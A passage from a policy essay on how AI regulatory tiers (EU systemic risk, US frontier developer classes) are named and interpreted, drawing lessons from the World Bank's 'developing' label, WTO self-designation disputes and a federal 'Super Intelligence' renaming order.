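| Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably systemic risk |
| Arc Institute (Evo 2) | Not covered | Not covered | Below the threshold |

All four companies with disclosed incidents would already be in the highest tiers, so extra criteria would not have changed their classification. Regulators had a more basic problem, which was finding out what had happened. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI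 rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was treating the incidents at the laboratories as the first test of the EU's new powers.

A lack of reported break-ins is weak evidence that smaller developers are safe, because large developers run more tests and publish more about them. Suppose four large companies each run 1,000 hacking tests a year, fifty small ones each run 10, and every test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a break-in. The large companies would have about four break-ins in total. The small ones would have a 61% chance of having none, even though each of their tests was just as risky. Small companies might also fail to notice a break-in, or not report it.

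Kimi K3 is a better test of the tiers because it probably exceeds the European threshold but not the American one. A capability trigger could fairly easily cover models that the American threshold misses, because officials can download the weights and test them without Moonshot's help. The results would come too late to control copies already in circulation, but officials could use them to warn hospitals and security teams what to prepare for. A law could require tests before release, but it would be hard to enforce against a developer that does no business in the country.

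Evo 2 falls outside every tier. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb. That is less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a fortieth of the American one. Its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data because they worried about misuse. The Commission might also struggle to designate Evo 2, because it can designate only general-purpose models, and under its guidelines such a model can normally produce language, or images or video from text.

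President Biden's executive order, since revoked, addressed this by adding to its general cutoff a separate one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded that cutoff by a factor of about 22. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor any of the state laws has a similar provision. Restoring one would cover specialised biology models without bringing in hundreds of ordinary chatbots. Many of the models covered would be harmless tools for medical research, so the first duties should be a short notice and a test for dangerous abilities, with further duties only for models that fail the test.

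## Naming the tiers

Evo 2 is outside every tier in the American and European laws. Its developer could truthfully tell a hospital that the EU doesn't class the model as posing systemic risk, and the hospital might assume someone had checked. People often act on the name of a category without reading its definition, as the World Bank found with the word "developing".

### How "developing" came to cover most of the world

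President Truman's 1949 plan for technical aid referred to "underdeveloped" countries. According to Farias, in *Outlook for the 'Developing country' category*, "developing" later replaced that word because the "-ing" ending suggests movement. High income alone didn't make a country "developed" in ordinary speech. In 1980, four of the five countries with the highest GDP per capita were oil exporters, and people still called them developing.

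The Bank used a simpler rule: it called all low- and middle-income countries developing. Two of its staff, Tariq Khokhar and Umar Serajuddin, questioned this in 2015 in *Should we continue to use the term “developing world”?* They described the rule as a convenience and objected mainly that the group had become too varied. Mexico's GNI per capita was $9,860, almost 40 times Malawi's $250. About 71% of Malawi's people lived in extreme poverty, compared with 3% of Mexico's.

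The division had once matched the data better. In 1960, countries formed two distinct clusters, one with few births per woman and few infant deaths, and the other with many of both. By 2013, most countries had low rates of both. The United Nations had also just adopted development goals for every country, whereas most of its earlier goals applied only to developing countries.

The 2016 edition of the *World Development Indicators*, the World Bank's main collection of statistics, dropped the distinction. Its regional figures now covered every country in a region, so East Asia included Japan. Some users still wanted worldwide totals that excluded high-income economies, so the Bank kept these in its database but stopped using the old name for that group.

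The Bank still uses "developing" elsewhere. In June, the World Bank (2026) forecast that growth in "developing economies" would fall to 3.6% this year, and in November it titled a press release *Developing Countries’ External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026). Three Bank economists had argued against this usage in the World Bank's *Time to stop referring to the “developing world”*, noting that the term typically covered 135 countries with 84% of the world's people. They suggested "low- and middle-income countries" for writers who really need just two groups.

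Zócalo Public Square's *Good Riddance to the World Bank's "Developing" Nations* predicted that staff would keep using the term "developing", or invent an equivalent, because so much aid depends on income cutoffs. The prediction has been right so far. An AI law that attaches duties to a tier's name will probably make that name just as hard to drop.

### Self-declared status at the World Trade Organization

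The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets its members decide for themselves whether they are developing countries. Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* that WTO agreements contain no legal definition of the term. Members that claim the status can ask for "special and differential treatment", which includes more time to carry out agreements, lighter commitments in negotiations and help building expertise. If an agreement gave most members two years to end a subsidy and developing members five, a country could gain three years by calling itself developing.

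The United States objects to this system. In a December paper on WTO reform, the Office of the US Trade Representative called it unacceptable for "significant players in the trading system" to receive preferential treatment, and untenable for some members to escape the rules forever (USTR, 2025). *US targets S&DT self-designation as China defends rules-based system* (Kanth, 2026) reports that American officials at the WTO's March ministerial conference in Cameroon blamed self-designation for all the organization's problems.

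China, India, South Africa and other members defended letting countries declare themselves developing, according to the University of Adelaide's *Reforming Special and Differential Treatment for Developing Countries in the WTO* (2023). Defenders of developing-country status cite income per person, which in China and India is still far below that of rich members. American critics cite the total size of China's economy, the second largest in the world.

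This disagreement resembles the one in AI law over hazard and capacity. A country's total output indicates how much its trade policies affect others, while its income per person indicates how easily it can bear an obligation. A large, fairly poor country has high total output but low income per person, and the single word "developing" can't convey both.

Three members have given up future benefits without settling that argument:

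- Brazil agreed in March 2019 to begin forgoing special treatment in WTO negotiations, while the United States backed its bid to join the OECD.
- South Korea announced in October 2019 that it would not seek special treatment in future negotiations. It kept its benefits under existing agreements, which mattered most to its farmers.
- China made a similar announcement in September 2025 but kept its developing-country status. The Standard's *China says it won't change developing country status but will forgo benefits* reports that the United States had wanted it to renounce the benefits completely.

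PBS quoted a Chinese official as saying that developing-country status and special treatment were "related but distinct", and that China "will always be a developing country". China evidently values the name even when it brings no new benefits. South Korea's case shows how far a country's self-declared status can differ from its income, since the World Bank had classed it as high-income for years.

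The wider dispute over special treatment continues at the WTO. *Sharp divisions emerge at WTO over future of S&DT* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on July 27, 2026, most developing members, including China, opposed a group led by the United States and the EU that wants special treatment to be temporary, targeted and backed by evidence. The article's publisher, Third World Network, campaigns on the developing countries' side. Neither side can impose its view because the WTO decides by consensus.

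### Assignment, consequences and merit

The word "developing" combines answers to three questions: who assigns the label, what it entitles or obliges its holder to do, and what it implies about the holder's merit. China changed its answer to only the second question. The table applies the same questions to AI policy labels.

| Label | Who assigns it | What follows | What people may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
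| Developing (World Bank) | Bank staff, from income | Nothing by itself | The country is behind |
| Developing (WTO) | The member itself | It can claim special treatment | The country needs help |
| Frontier developer | The company applies the legal test, and the authorities can disagree | Basic safety duties | The company is among the most advanced |
| Large frontier developer | Same | A safety framework and other duties | Its models are more dangerous than a smaller company's |
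| Systemic risk (EU) | The law presumes it from compute, or the Commission designates the model | Evaluation, security and other duties | Someone has found the model dangerous |

American AI developers initially classify themselves, as WTO members do. But the AI laws define each class, so a regulator can prove that a developer has classified itself wrongly. If an AI law left "large" undefined, as the WTO leaves its own classes undefined, few companies would call themselves large and take on the extra duties.

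### What "frontier" and "systemic risk" suggest

"Frontier" suggests the newest and most capable models, but a fixed compute cutoff will cover ordinary ones as training runs grow. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in 2025, the largest run in 2028 would take about 6.3 × 10^28 operations. A company that trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations that year would legally be a frontier developer, even though it used less than 1/500 as much compute as the largest run.

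The legal term probably also leaves out Kimi K3, which most people would include. A journalist who used the legal list to find the most advanced models would therefore pick some weak ones and miss one of the strongest.

The October dispute over the 10^25 cutoff was partly about the word "frontier", since people can object when a law applies it to older models. California's SB 1047 had avoided this problem by using the term "covered model", which means only that the law applies to the model. Legislators could use "covered" for a fixed or falling cutoff and reserve "frontier" for one that rises with the largest training runs.

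"Large" causes a different confusion because it describes the company, not the model. The states and the FRONTIER Act also define it differently, so a contract that required extra insurance from any "large frontier developer" would have to specify which law's definition applies.

The EU's "systemic risk" label sounds more like a judgment that a model is dangerous. In banking, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through the financial system. The AI Act uses the term more broadly, for serious effects on areas such as health, safety and society that can spread at scale. But most models with the label get it because of their total training compute, before anyone has shown that they could have such effects. The label might lead a customer to avoid a harmless video generator.

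The Commission could reduce this problem by describing such models as having "presumed systemic risk" until it has assessed them. This would match the Act's wording and distinguish them from models the Commission has examined and designated individually.

### When a low tier looks like a safety certificate

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a small open-weight model and advertises it as "below every government's risk threshold". The claim could be true even if the model gave detailed help with making a pathogen, because the thresholds are based only on compute and revenue.

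Some tier names can be mistaken for safety findings. The Center for AI Policy's model bill called its lowest tier "low-concern" and initially placed systems there by compute alone. A small biology model could therefore have been officially labeled "low-concern" before anyone tested it. "Not assessed" would be more accurate, or the law could leave companies outside the tiers unnamed.

Under American securities law, a company that sells shares to the public must state in its prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved them, and claiming otherwise is a crime. An AI law could likewise require any advertisement that mentions a tier to state that the tier reflects compute and revenue, and that no agency has found the model safe. If an agency had tested the model, the developer could publish the result separately.

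A neutral name works better than a loaded one with a disclaimer. World Bank staff had tried to make clear that "developing" was not a judgment on any country, but two of them still concluded that the Bank's data publications should drop the term.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in nearly every field. The order's term is much broader and includes email spam filters. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

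The name therefore changed while its legal content stayed the same, and no company gained or lost a safety duty as a result. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Dickey also describes existing legal definitions as unchanged for now. But the merit implied by the name changed a great deal. The White House said the new term better captured the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities".

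Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) explains that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a law defining Super Intelligence, so the term's meaning could change later. The order set no date for agencies to switch terms and left existing documents unchanged.

Agencies have switched unevenly from "AI" to "Super Intelligence". Giella found that a State Department page described an economic security initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. An Energy Department announcement also used "AI" in its descriptions of half of its 12 science projects. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near superintelligence.

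Using one term with two meanings can cause legal trouble. This month, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. If Congress passed such a ban using the order's definition, it would outlaw spam filters and most other AI, which Sanders presumably didn't intend.

Renaming also makes records harder to search. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* refers to a July 2025 policy on exporting AI technology as "The American SI Stack". Someone who searched documents from 2025 for that phrase would miss the original policy. A legislature that renames a tier should list the old name beside the new one, especially if contracts or other laws use the old name.

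### Descriptive names and numbers

Numbered tiers avoid most of these implications. "Tier 2" doesn't suggest that a company is advanced, dangerous or safe, and it stays accurate when the cutoff moves. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, already sorts the world's most important banks into numbered buckets, and banks in higher buckets must hold more capital.

People can't interpret a tier number unless they know the scale, including which end is stricter. US law puts the most tightly controlled drugs in Schedule I, while the laboratories with the strictest precautions are at biosafety level 4. A customer could easily take "Tier 1 developer" as praise. Adding a tier between two others also means renumbering those after it or creating a "Tier 1A".

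Numbering the tiers also implies a single scale. The FRONTIER Act separates tiers by revenue and spending, so a developer in the lowest tier could have a more dangerous model than one in the highest. Calling the tiers 1, 2 and 3 would obscure this at least as much as "large" and "very large" do.

| Kind of name | Example | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the field | Frontier developer | Easy to remember | Becomes wrong as the field advances |
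| Judgment of danger | Systemic risk | Shows why the duties exist | Treats a presumption as a finding |
| Indicator | High-income country | Claims only what someone measured | Needs changing if the indicator changes |
| Duty | Audit-required developer | Tells the company what to do | Needs changing if the duty changes |
| Number | Tier 2 | Survives changes to cutoffs and duties | Needs explaining |

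The Bank's four income groups have fairly good names because the names refer to what the Bank measures. A reader can tell from "upper-middle-income" roughly where a country's average income falls, and the name implies nothing about the country's schools or government. AI tiers are harder to name this way because they combine compute with revenue, and "high-compute, high-revenue developer" is too clumsy for everyday use.

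AI tiers are better named after the duties they impose, since those duties are the main reason the tiers exist. The FRONTIER Act's three classes could be called "reporting", "audit-required" and "verification-required" developers. The names include "required" because "verified developer" would sound like an endorsement even if the verifier had found serious faults.

Changing the names now would have a drawback, because California, New York and Illinois already regulate "frontier developers" and companies have written their policies around the term. Congress could keep "frontier developer" for the lowest tier, to match the states, and use the names based on duties for the two higher tiers. That would at least remove the conflict between the state and federal meanings of "large".
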